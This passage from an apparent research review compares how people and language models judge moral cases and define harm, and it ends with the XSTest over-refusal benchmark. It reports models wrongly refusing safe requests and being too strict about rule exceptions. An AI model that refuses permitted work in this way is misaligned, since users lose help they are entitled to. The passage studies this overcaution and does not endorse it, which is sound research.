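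Critics doubted that people share a moral space. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that one person might judge moral similarity by catastrophic consequences and another by fairness, in which case averaging their ratings would mix different concepts. Peterson and the psychologist Steven Verheyen tested this with 475 engineering students in Texas, 392 of whom passed the study's checks. The students read ten cases, two for each of five principles. For example, the two autonomy cases concerned internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs and chose a principle for every case. Verheyen and Peterson then used multidimensional scaling, which places the cases on a map so that the distances between them match the average ratings as closely as possible.

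On a three-dimensional map, the two cases for each principle were close together, but a two-dimensional map could not separate autonomy from fairness. For each of the ten cases, students chose the intended principle more often than any other, though only 9% of students assigned all ten as intended. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99 in both versions of the survey, but two students' ratings correlated on average at only 0.29 in one version and 0.23 in the other. When the researchers kept just one case per principle, most of the maps were no better than chance, so the structure came mainly from the similarity between the two cases for each principle.

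The test supports only a rough shared map, and only at the level of the group. It provides little evidence about boundaries, because Verheyen and Peterson chose the cases as clear examples of their principles. To show that a prototype model puts the boundary of fairness where people do, researchers would need cases that fall between the clusters.

### Robins, penguins and word probabilities

Most comparisons with neural networks use ordinary categories, often the lists of birds, fruit and furniture that Eleanor Rosch published in the 1970s. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, on 565 of Rosch's items. They measured the probability each model gave to statements such as the word *bird* following "A robin is a", and found correlations with human typicality ratings of between 0.24 and 0.41.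 Larger models generally did better, but a simple program that counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia came close to some of the smaller networks.

A second test used an invented property. People are more willing to extend an unfamiliar trait to all birds when they learn that robins have it than when they learn that penguins do. Misra and colleagues measured how probable models found "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", correcting for the models' tendency to repeat phrases. The results again correlated modestly with typicality (0.27 to 0.45), and larger models did no better than small ones.

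Later results depend on how researchers measure typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman found ChatGPT's typicality ratings comparable to those of human participants, with agreement of 0.60 to 0.64. The weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found in 2025 came from distances between internal representations, which may miss information that a model uses when asked for ratings.

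Shani and colleagues used Rosch's lists together with McCloskey and Glucksberg's to score how well a model's clusters match human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The layers that separated categories best tended to reflect typicality worse than the input layer did. A researcher who looks for *harm* in a single layer could therefore find that it separates harmful from harmless cases cleanly but barely reflects which harms people consider typical.

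The same study concludes that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Part of that result probably follows from the method. The clustering algorithm chooses groups that are compact in the model's space, and compactness in that space is half of what the efficiency score rewards. The human categories were not fitted to that space, so they start at a disadvantage.

Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples of 187 everyday concepts, such as kinds of dog or kinds of glass, and gave eight open models the same task. At best, about a quarter of a model's top five examples were also among the five that came most readily to people. Some models made up examples by copying the pattern of real names. One listed real names such as *abete rosso* (red fir), then added a "white Scotch fir", which does not exist.

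Models did better at recognizing examples than at producing them. Given a list of people's examples, they picked the right everyday concept, such as *fir*, 84% to 98% of the time, but the right broader category, such as *plant*, only 38% to 64% of the time. The researchers also tested whether models assigned a higher probability of membership to the example people named most readily than to the one they named least readily. LLaMA-3.1-70B, the best model, matched people's ordering on 73% of concepts for which people had few examples and 61% of those for which they had many (chance is 50%). It did better when one example clearly dominated people's lists.

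### Sorting with a network's own features

Researchers can also build prototypes and exemplars from a network's internal description of each item and test which sort the items better. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, did this with 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as *bird*, *ship* and *truck*. They collected more than 500,000 human answers, about 51 per picture, and fitted each model to the full spread of answers instead of the majority label. People gave the official label 95% of the time on average, but this ranged from 9% to 100% across pictures.

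Prototype models predicted people's choices better than exemplar models did when both used features from networks trained to classify images. Neither kind of model predicted them well with older hand-designed features or with features from a network trained without labels. Battleday and colleagues made a weaker claim for prototypes in the version they published in 2020. They concluded that rich features combined with flexible models capture people's decisions best, and that simple prototype models can do about as well as exemplar models.

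Training may explain why averages work so well here. The border between two simple prototypes is flat, because it consists of the points equally far from both. The last step of an image classifier also draws flat borders, so training pushes the earlier layers to represent pictures in a way that makes the categories separable by flat borders. Exemplar models can draw more curved borders, but this helps little once the network has made the categories separable by flat ones. The success of exemplar models in the laboratory may therefore be compatible with the success of prototypes on photographs, since each depends on the features that researchers supply.

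Doubt about these photographs also differs from doubt about the tenant's consent. People hesitate because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a sharper photograph would usually show whether it contains a ship or a bird. More detail would not settle an absolute borderline case.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, made a similar comparison with a language model. They gave LLaMA3-70B, a 2024 model, short descriptions of everyday objects and recorded its activations just before it named each object. They then sorted 962 objects into 23 categories, building the categories each time from every object except the one being sorted. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average was right 90.87% of the time, and the exemplar method was right 87.46%.

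This gap is weak evidence for prototypes. Xu and colleagues' exemplar formula averages the similarities within a category, whereas Nosofsky's adds them up. In the car example, averaging would divide deception's 0.611 by four and reticence's 0.305 by two, giving 0.153 for each and lowering the probability of deception from 0.67 to 0.50. A summed version might have scored higher or lower on the real data. Both percentages also measure how well the formulas recover human labels, not which method the language model itself uses, if it uses either.

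The selection of items matters more for boundaries. Before testing, Xu and colleagues removed objects that belonged to more than one category, along with categories that had fewer than ten members. That is reasonable for testing whether categories exist in the activations at all, but it removes many of the objects on which prototype and exemplar accounts would be most likely to give different answers. The model was also better with concrete things, whereas *consent* and *fairness* are abstract. It named 89% of the objects correctly from their descriptions but only 72% of a much wider vocabulary that included verbs and abstract words.

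### Broken engines and exceptions

A concept also includes knowledge of when its usual features fail. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested this with 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and *fast*, by measuring the probability a model gave the feature word in different contexts. The probability should be highest for airplanes with strong engines, lower and about equal for airplanes in general and red airplanes, lower still for airplanes with broken engines, and lowest for slow airplanes.

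They ran the test on ten sizes of Pythia (a 2023 model family) and two sizes of OLMo 3 (2025). Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The smallest Pythia model handled the equivalent of red airplanes correctly for 71% of pairs, and two larger Pythia models did so for 96%. But larger models did worse when a context should have strengthened the expectation. The smallest Pythia model passed that test for 82% of pairs, and the largest OLMo 3 model for 50%. Models of every size often failed to lower the expectation for the equivalent of broken engines, with pass rates of 45% to 58%.

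Models did worst at comparing broken airplanes with slow ones, ordering only 10% to 24% of pairs correctly. Some of these failures may come from word association, because *slow* and *fast* often occur together, so reading one can make the other more probable. Still, when Mun and colleagues had a second language model judge free-form answers, its judgments correlated strongly with the probability scores (0.88).

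One experiment tested what kind of text produces flexible knowledge by training a small network of 68 million parameters on children's stories about two made-up groups, *valins*, who are poor, and *pezzdens*, which are fast. When trained only on flat repetitions of the association, the network kept it despite irrelevant details in 90% of tests but strengthened it in a suitable context in only 3%. With text that explained when the association holds, the network strengthened it in a suitable context in 62% of tests but kept it despite irrelevant details in only 35%. Text consisting only of exceptions nearly erased the association. A mixture of all the kinds of text did best overall, but the network still got only 51% of the orderings right. The experiment used one small network and two invented associations, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. If the pattern does,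 a developer who teaches a model about harm by repeating a general statement could get a model that ignores relevant changes to a story as well as irrelevant ones.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues compared rules and exemplars directly in 2022. To illustrate their method, suppose a network learns that large red and large blue shapes belong to A and small red ones to B, and is then shown a small blue one. The simplest rule classifies by size and puts the new shape in B. An exemplar model gives A and B nearly equal probabilities, because the new shape differs in one feature from the large blue shapes in A and in one from the small red shapes in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the new shape's total similarity is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 to A and 0.2 to B, so the probability of A is 0.55.

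Small networks trained on artificial data generalized more by rule when they used what they had learned in training, and mostly by exemplar when they used examples in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text generalized from the prompt in a significantly rule-based way, and larger models did so more. Prototypes, exemplars and rules may therefore each describe the same network under different conditions. A model given ten verdicts on harm in a prompt could draw a different boundary than if it had been trained on them.

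### From furniture to fairness

Most of this evidence concerns birds, furniture and vehicles. None of these network studies measured where a model draws the boundary of harm, consent or fairness. *LECAT* comes closest, because a quarter of its pairs are stereotypes about nationality or gender, and some of these include evaluative features such as *hardworking* and *childish*. But it tested whether a model links a trait to a group, not which behaviour the model would count as childish.

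Extending the tests to moral categories would require whole stories, because a single word such as *deception* does not describe a case. Researchers would also have to decide which features to use to place the stories in a space. People agree that wings matter to being a bird, but those who disagree about the tenant's consent may also disagree about whether the visitor's hidden purpose matters at all. Researchers can avoid choosing the features in advance by collecting similarity ratings, as Verheyen and Peterson's study did, but the number of pairs to rate grows quickly, from 45 for ten stories to 4,950 for a hundred.

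Both similarity models also need a contrasting category. In a set of images with ten categories, a photograph that does not show a ship shows one of nine other things. But acts that are not deceptive, such as cooking dinner and telling the truth, are too varied to have a useful average, so the results would depend on which ones the researchers included. An act can also be both deceptive and kind, but the choice rule treats these as alternatives by dividing a single total between them. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each concept would avoid forcing a choice.

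Researchers would then need stories on which the three accounts disagree, and enough answers per story to estimate their spread. They would also need to hold back some stories to test the fitted models. Landy and Bartels (2018) proposed a further method, which uses people's inferences from one category to another to test theories of moral judgment. Misra and colleagues' test with the robins that can dax could be adapted to do the same with language models. For example, a person or a model could be told that someone has lied, then asked how likely the liar is to break a promise.

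The rule account needs its own test, because similarity may be the wrong starting point for moral concepts. Ariel James argues that acts falling under an abstract moral concept need not resemble one another, and that people classify them by checking whether someone has observed certain general and unconditional commands. Suppose a second seller warms his engine only because the morning is freezing, and his car has no fault. Both sellers are at 6.5 on the line that measures reliance on words, so the prototype and exemplar models must treat them identically, while a rule about deliberately causing a false belief separates them. If people judged the two sellers differently and a language model did not, the model would be failing to account for the purpose behind the act, even if it had agreed with people about every spoken lie.

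## Right and wrong, and what high correlations hide

Most moral comparisons of people and language models have both rate short descriptions of acts and check how closely the ratings agree, rather than fitting prototypes or rules. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, describe the field as focused mainly on matching human judgments of carefully selected scenarios. A match doesn't show whether people and models have the same reasons for their verdicts, because *wrong* evaluates an act but describes little about it. The same verdict can rest on harm, unfairness or a lack of consent.

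The best-known result comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 464 scenarios from five earlier studies, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model rated each from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. For one of the five studies, they could also compare the model with people grouped by gender and age, and every correlation was above 0.93.

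Dillion and colleagues called this a single anecdote and suggested that the task might be easy because many of the scenarios have an obvious wrongdoer, obvious damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions competed. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

### Shame him, shave him

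Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were too close to the models' training data. They argued that because a language model learns from sequences of words, it should treat similarly worded sentences alike even when they mean different things. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. For example, someone who cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him in the original does it to shave him in the reworded version.

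The study used ratings from 374 people in the United States, each of whom saw either the originals or the reworded versions. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur, the same Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. With the rewording, people's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

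| Rater | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average shift (points) | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The 2023 result therefore held up on the original wording but largely disappeared on the new wording. GPT-4o-mini gave a high score to a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (3.86) and almost the same score to one for the rightfully convicted (3.81), while people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35.

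### Odd sentences and old models

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text, not of meaning. Their conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, better than it fits the other models. Rewording shifted Llama's and Centaur's ratings more than half as far as it shifted people's. After correction for multiple tests, the two models' original and reworded ratings were not reliably more alike than people's. The pattern of their shifts still differed from people's. Separate lines relating reworded ratings to original ones fitted people and each model significantly better than one shared line did.

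Another problem is that there are only thirty sentences, and some describe implausible events, such as a person rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or shutting a lift door on an elderly mosquito. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people rated the reworded sentences more confusing than the originals, at 2.70 on average against 1.45. They then wrote 72 rewordings that made sense, changing the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention, and collected ratings from 727 people. The ratings of four models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025, correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones, but the models' average error was not reliably larger on the new ones.

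On Schröder's sentences, the same four models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But disagreement marks a borderline case, so the second adjustment removes some of what a test of boundaries is meant to measure. Dillion and colleagues accept that this adjustment cannot distinguish a noisy human average from a case that people really dispute.

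Noise in the averages probably explains little of the gaps Schröder's team found between people and models. About 187 people rated each version, and their ratings of the shaving sentence had a standard deviation of 2.26, so the standard error of the average was roughly 2.26/√187 ≈ 0.17. The gap between people and GPT-4o-mini on that sentence was 4.3 points. Some of the model's worst failures were also on ordinary sentences. It gave −3.90 to someone who ran on the course during a marathon in order to win, while people gave an average of 1.22.

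The new rewordings may have been easier in a different way, because they varied the features that Dillion's team suggested in 2023 a model could easily detect. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either set of pairs on a model released in 2026. GPT-5's correlation of 0.97 over all 144 of Dillion's scenarios makes it unlikely that a current frontier model would fail as broadly as GPT-4o-mini did, but it doesn't show how such a model would respond to the scenarios about the beard or the prisoners.

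### What a correlation counts

The usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is people's average rating of a case, y is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all cases. Suppose both averages are zero. A clear case that people put at 3 and the model at 4 adds 12 to the top of the fraction. A borderline case that people put at 0.5 and the model at −0.5 takes away only 0.25, so it would take 48 such disagreements to cancel one clear agreement. If the earlier example's 90 clear cases had ratings like these, half of them good and half bad, and the model put all ten borderline cases on the wrong side, the correlation would still be above 0.99.

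Schröder's original scenarios come close to this. People's average ratings were more than 2 points from neutral for 29 of the 30. A program that rated every good act 4 and every bad act −4, without distinguishing degrees of good or bad, would have a correlation with people of 0.99, calculated from the published averages. That is as high as the correlation of any model in the study. The rewording moved 28 of the 30 cases to within 2 points of neutral. Part of the drop in correlation would therefore have happened to any judge, because an error of a given size lowers the correlation more when the human averages are close together.

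A high correlation also doesn't show that a model puts the cut-off between good and bad where people do. If a model rated every act 2 points lower than people do, the correlation would still be perfect, but an act that people rate at 1, mildly good, would get −1. Matthew Grizzard's team compared how two ChatGPT models from before 2025 and 940 people rated 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

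### The whistleblower's motives

People and models can also agree about a person's moral character but disagree about why he acted. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated his moral character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and a wish to harm a colleague. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions, the newest from 2025.

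When the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people in the smaller group rated his character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale. Every model also rated it higher, by 0.62 to 2.61 points. The ratings of his motives did not match. People rated him no more eager to help others (a change of −0.01), while every model rated him more eager, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated him 0.66 points more hostile, while the models' hostility ratings changed by between −0.38 and 0.49 points.

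Perceived hostility also mattered less to the models' ratings of the physician's character. When his action was the same, each extra point of hostility that people perceived went with a character rating about 0.14 lower. For most of the models, the rating was between 0.07 lower and 0.01 higher. These are associations between ratings given in the same response, so they can't establish whether a judgment about motive produced the verdict. Several models also gave the top score so often that their ratings had little room to vary.

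One high correlation in the study is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's average character ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.92 with people's, yet it rated the physician who kept quiet (4.09) and the one who went to the press (4.08) almost identically. The correlation came entirely from its ratings of the other two versions.

If models infer kinder motives than people do, the two should disagree most about reports that look spiteful. A physician might report a rival's billing the week before both apply for the same post. People may suspect that he wants the rival out of the way, while a model infers that he wants to protect patients. Wu and Dreher did not test such a case, and a model may handle spite well when the story states it outright.

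### When breaking the rule is fine

Circumstances can make a normally wrong act acceptable. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, assembled 148 stories about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into a summer camp's pool. They varied who would gain, who would lose and whether the act defeated the purpose of the rule. Only 5% of people would let someone skip the line because their flight left in three hours, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first. Other cases divided people more. When the camp's rule was meant to keep splashes off the children's art, 32% would still allow a cannonball by a girl too small to make much noise but big enough to splash.

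InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, agreed with the majority on 64% of the stories, compared with 61% for always answering no. Nearly all its mistakes were refusals to allow an exception, and 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. When the researchers prompted it to consider the rule's purpose and what was at stake first, agreement rose only to 66%, but the share of its errors that were too strict fell to about two thirds.

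Newer models sometimes break rules, though not necessarily where people do. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, reported that models tended to agree with people in clear scenarios and that most were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave Scherrer's ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models and found them more decisive than the earlier models, with 19 usually keeping to the rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then changed the dilemmas by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the chooser's own family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

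A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models'. Family moved people most (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and stated benefits (8), whereas most models responded most to stated benefits. Agreement on the unchanged dilemmas was also a poor guide to agreement on the shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the unchanged dilemmas, but its shifts for family correlated with theirs at only 0.09. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, agreed on 35%, yet its shifts for suffering correlated at 0.61.

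The survey is too small to rank models by these correlations. Each person saw one of a dilemma's four versions, so each version had about 33 answers if people were divided equally among them. If opinion is split 50–50, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/33), or about 12 percentage points, which is as large as the average shift. A model that matched the public's true shifts exactly might therefore still score a low correlation.

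### Case 1 or option A

We can compare a model's boundaries with people's only if its verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier test in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of LLaMa2-7B's apparent preferences. For LLaMa3.1-70B, a larger model from 2024, the new labels changed 20% of answers, and swapping the two case numbers changed 37%.

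Oh and Demberg also found a fault in the earlier design. In data generated by its procedure, choosing the first option spared pets about three times as often as it spared humans, so a model that always picked the first option would seem to prefer pets. When they balanced the order, some of the models chose more or less at random on several of the questions. The models were accurate across different formats when no values conflicted, so the unstable answers were concentrated on the contested cases.

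Their models are old now, but researchers still study the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 among its models, separates the effects of the answer's position and wording from a model's stance. Some changed answers are ordinary inconsistency, so *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) puts the unchanged question to each model several times. This gives a baseline for judging the effect of a trivial edit, such as changing the weather.

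Stable answers can also be hard to interpret. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports tests of models on thousands of rewritten versions of a well-known scenario that tempts an AI agent into insider trading. Rewording strongly affected what four models did (Cramér's V above 0.53, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule against insider trading in 27,000 trials. They may firmly grasp why insider trading is wrong, or their training may have taught them to recognise this particular published scenario and refuse.

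### Better tests of the edge

Two stories that differ in one relevant feature form a minimal pair, like the shaming and shaving of the elder. Between those two stories, people's average rating shifted by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08. Comparing shifts isolates the response to the changed feature, because a model that rated every story 2 points more harshly than people do would still shift by the same amount as people. Researchers also need to compare the verdicts, since a model and people can shift equally and still reach different verdicts.

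Each pair also needs a control in which the words change but the meaning does not, such as cutting off the beard to humiliate the elder instead of to shame him. A person's judgment would change when *shave* replaces *shame*, but not when *humiliate* does. A model whose judgment changes in both cases is unstable, and one whose judgment changes in neither is missing the difference in meaning.

Varying a case in small steps can show where the boundary lies. In one of Jin and colleagues' stories, a stranger offers Hank from $100 to $1 million, depending on the version, to damage his neighbour's property, for instance by painting the mailbox blue. Suppose half of people accept the deal once it reaches $10,000, but a model accepts it only from $100,000. The full range of offers would show that the model's boundary is ten times higher, but a test that used only the lowest and highest offers would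 show perfect agreement.

Researchers can also look for disagreement deliberately. They might write several hundred stories, predict how a judge who followed the wording would rate each one and how a judge who followed the agent's purpose would, and keep the stories where the two predictions differ most. Schröder's team did a simple version of this when they kept the wording similar and changed the meaning. Such a test doesn't measure how often people and models disagree in ordinary use, because the stories were chosen to produce disagreement. If researchers choose the stories using trial answers, some of the disagreements will be flukes, so both people and models should rate the chosen stories again.

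Searching for disagreement also tends to turn up stories that make no sense, such as ones about elderly mosquitoes. Researchers can remove these by asking a separate group of people to rate how clear each story is before anyone judges it. They can then keep the stories that people understand but still disagree about.

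## Harm

An act harms someone by making things worse for them, and "worse" requires a comparison. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. This definition doesn't mention intention, duty or blame, so it appears to describe what happened to someone without evaluating anyone's conduct.

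Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients would recover from a disease without treatment. Treatment A saves 10 more. Treatment B saves 20 more but kills 10 who would have recovered. Sixty patients recover with either treatment, but only B harms anyone, because only B leaves some patients worse off than they would have been without treatment.

Richens and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure. Let u be how well a patient does, and u₀ how well the same patient would have done under some default, here no treatment. Then

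harm = average of max(0, u₀ − u)

benefit = average of max(0, u − u₀)

If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, A has a benefit of 0.1 and no harm, while B has a benefit of 0.2 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.1 for both, so a program that only maximizes recoveries scores them equally. A harm-averse program subtracts λ times the harm from the recovery rate, which gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.6 − 0.1λ. A therefore scores higher for any λ above zero. A third treatment that saved 25 more patients and killed 10 would score 0.65 − 0.1λ, and would beat A only if λ were below 0.5. The choice of λ can matter in practice. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose avoided 90% of the harm done by the most effective dose and lost only 2% of its effect.

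Recovery figures alone can't distinguish A from B. In a randomized trial of either one, about 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would recover, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Penalizing deaths after treatment B, as a substitute for a causal model, would favour the more harmful treatment if the disease changed so that A began to kill patients and B stopped. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, any scoring rule based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the program is retrained afterwards.

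### Golf clubs, insulin and a second thief

The measure also depends on the default. If A is the standard treatment, a doctor who leaves all 100 patients untreated harms the ten whom A would have saved. If the default is no treatment, the same doctor harms nobody but fails to benefit those ten.

The philosopher Ben Bradley used a case of this kind against the counterfactual account. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman only failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) ranks such cases among the most serious challenges to the account.

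In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) accepts the implication that Batman harms Robin by changing his mind and keeping the clubs. The Joker harms Robin, if only slightly, and does so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so that change must harm Robin too. Hanna adds that whether it does depends on how firmly Batman intended to give the clubs away. If Batman would probably have kept them anyway, Robin lost nothing when Batman changed his mind. Someone who still finds it odd to call this harm could say that a loss must reach a minimum size to count, but that would not exclude a case where Batman had been about to give Robin a fortune.

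Some omissions clearly harm people, as when a nurse forgets to give a patient insulin. The account has trouble distinguishing the nurse from everyone else who didn't give it. If not giving the insulin counts as an event, then the nurse harmed the patient, but so did a porter and a doctor from another ward, because she would have been better off had any of them given it. If a failure to act is not an event, none of them harmed her. Hanna notes that non-occurrences aren't obviously events. Excluding them keeps the account from implying that we harm people in every way we fail to help them, but it also makes the nurse's case harder to explain.

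Richens and colleagues solve both problems by choosing the default case by case. The default for a friend is to keep his own golf clubs, but the default for a shop clerk is to hand over clubs that a customer has already paid for, so the clerk does harm by keeping them. Likewise, giving the insulin is the default for the nurse but not for the porter. These verdicts seem right, but the defaults come from what each person owes to others. Someone who didn't know what nurses owe their patients could not work out who had harmed whom. The definition therefore does involve an evaluation, in the choice of default, and a model could know every medical fact about the patient and still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

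In cases of pre-emption, one harm prevents another. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple account implies that Alice did him no harm, which few people would accept. Richens and colleagues suggest measuring only the direct effect of Alice's act. They compare what happened with a situation where Alice does not steal the clubs and Eve still leaves Bob alone, as she in fact did. Bob keeps his clubs in that situation, so Alice harmed him.

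Another pair of cases shows that causal structure alone doesn't determine which effects to count. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The causal structure is the same, but it seems natural to say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, while some philosophers argue that she did not in the second. Something else, perhaps Alice's aim, must determine which comparison is relevant. Philosophers are still revising their accounts of harm to handle such problems. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, for example, argues that only some of the alternative acts in a situation are relevant to whether an act harmed someone.

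### An agent and a victim

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people make moral judgments using a mental template of two minds, an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers. Schein and Gray, in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, build on this to redefine harm as the perception, in varying degrees, that an intentional agent is damaging a vulnerable victim. In their theory, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how harmful it seems. Because people perceive harm by degrees, its boundary can widen over the years and differ between raters, as earlier studies found.

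This is a prototype account, like those psychologists apply to birds and furniture. According to *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people compare an act that breaks a norm with a prototype of harm, and a closer match produces a stronger judgment. A man kicking a child matches the prototype more closely than a company slightly underpaying a thousand suppliers, because in the company's case neither the agent nor the victim is a single person with an obvious mind.

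Schein and Gray also believe that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong and that seeing an act as wrong leads people to perceive harm. An article in The Psychologist says the template fills in harm that is apparently absent. For example, someone who disapproves of burning a flag in private may come to feel that it injures soldiers' families. This makes the theory hard to test with examples of victimless wrongs, because a person who condemns an act and then names a victim fits the theory whether they perceived the harm before or after judging the act wrong. A better test would vary how wrong an act seems while keeping its consequences fixed.

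The two accounts differ most clearly on accidents. Bradley argues that a boulder harms someone in the same way whether it falls by accident or somebody pushes it. The counterfactual account implies the same, since she would have been better off without either event. The template theory predicts that people will see more harm in the push, because the accidental fall has no agent. In the case of Alice and Eve, Alice's theft fits the template well because it has an intentional agent and an obvious victim, but the simple counterfactual account does not count it as harm. The ten patients whom treatment B kills are much worse off, but their doctor was trying to cure them, and people who saw only the total of 60 recoveries might not notice any victims.

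Hanna regards part of this pattern as a mistake. He thinks people tend to "moralize harm", calling an act harmful more readily if they consider it wrong or badly intended. Schein and Gray treat the same tendency as part of how the concept works. Researchers disagreed in a similar way about Knobe's chairman, with some building the moral judgment into the concept of intentional action and others calling it a bias. A language model that learns from human writing will probably acquire the moralized use of "harm". That would be useful in a model that predicts which stories readers will find harmful, but it would be a fault in one that counts a drug's side effects.

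### Killing a Python process

Developers train assistant models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. An over-refusal test checks whether models also refuse safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming words or topics, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, becomes one about how to kill a person. Models need to do well on both sets, since one that refused everything would pass every unsafe question.

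The test covered three models from 2023. Two were run both with and without a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The last column shows correct refusals minus wrongful ones, so a perfect model would score 100.

| Model (2023) | Safe questions fully refused | Unsafe questions fully refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 |
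| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 |

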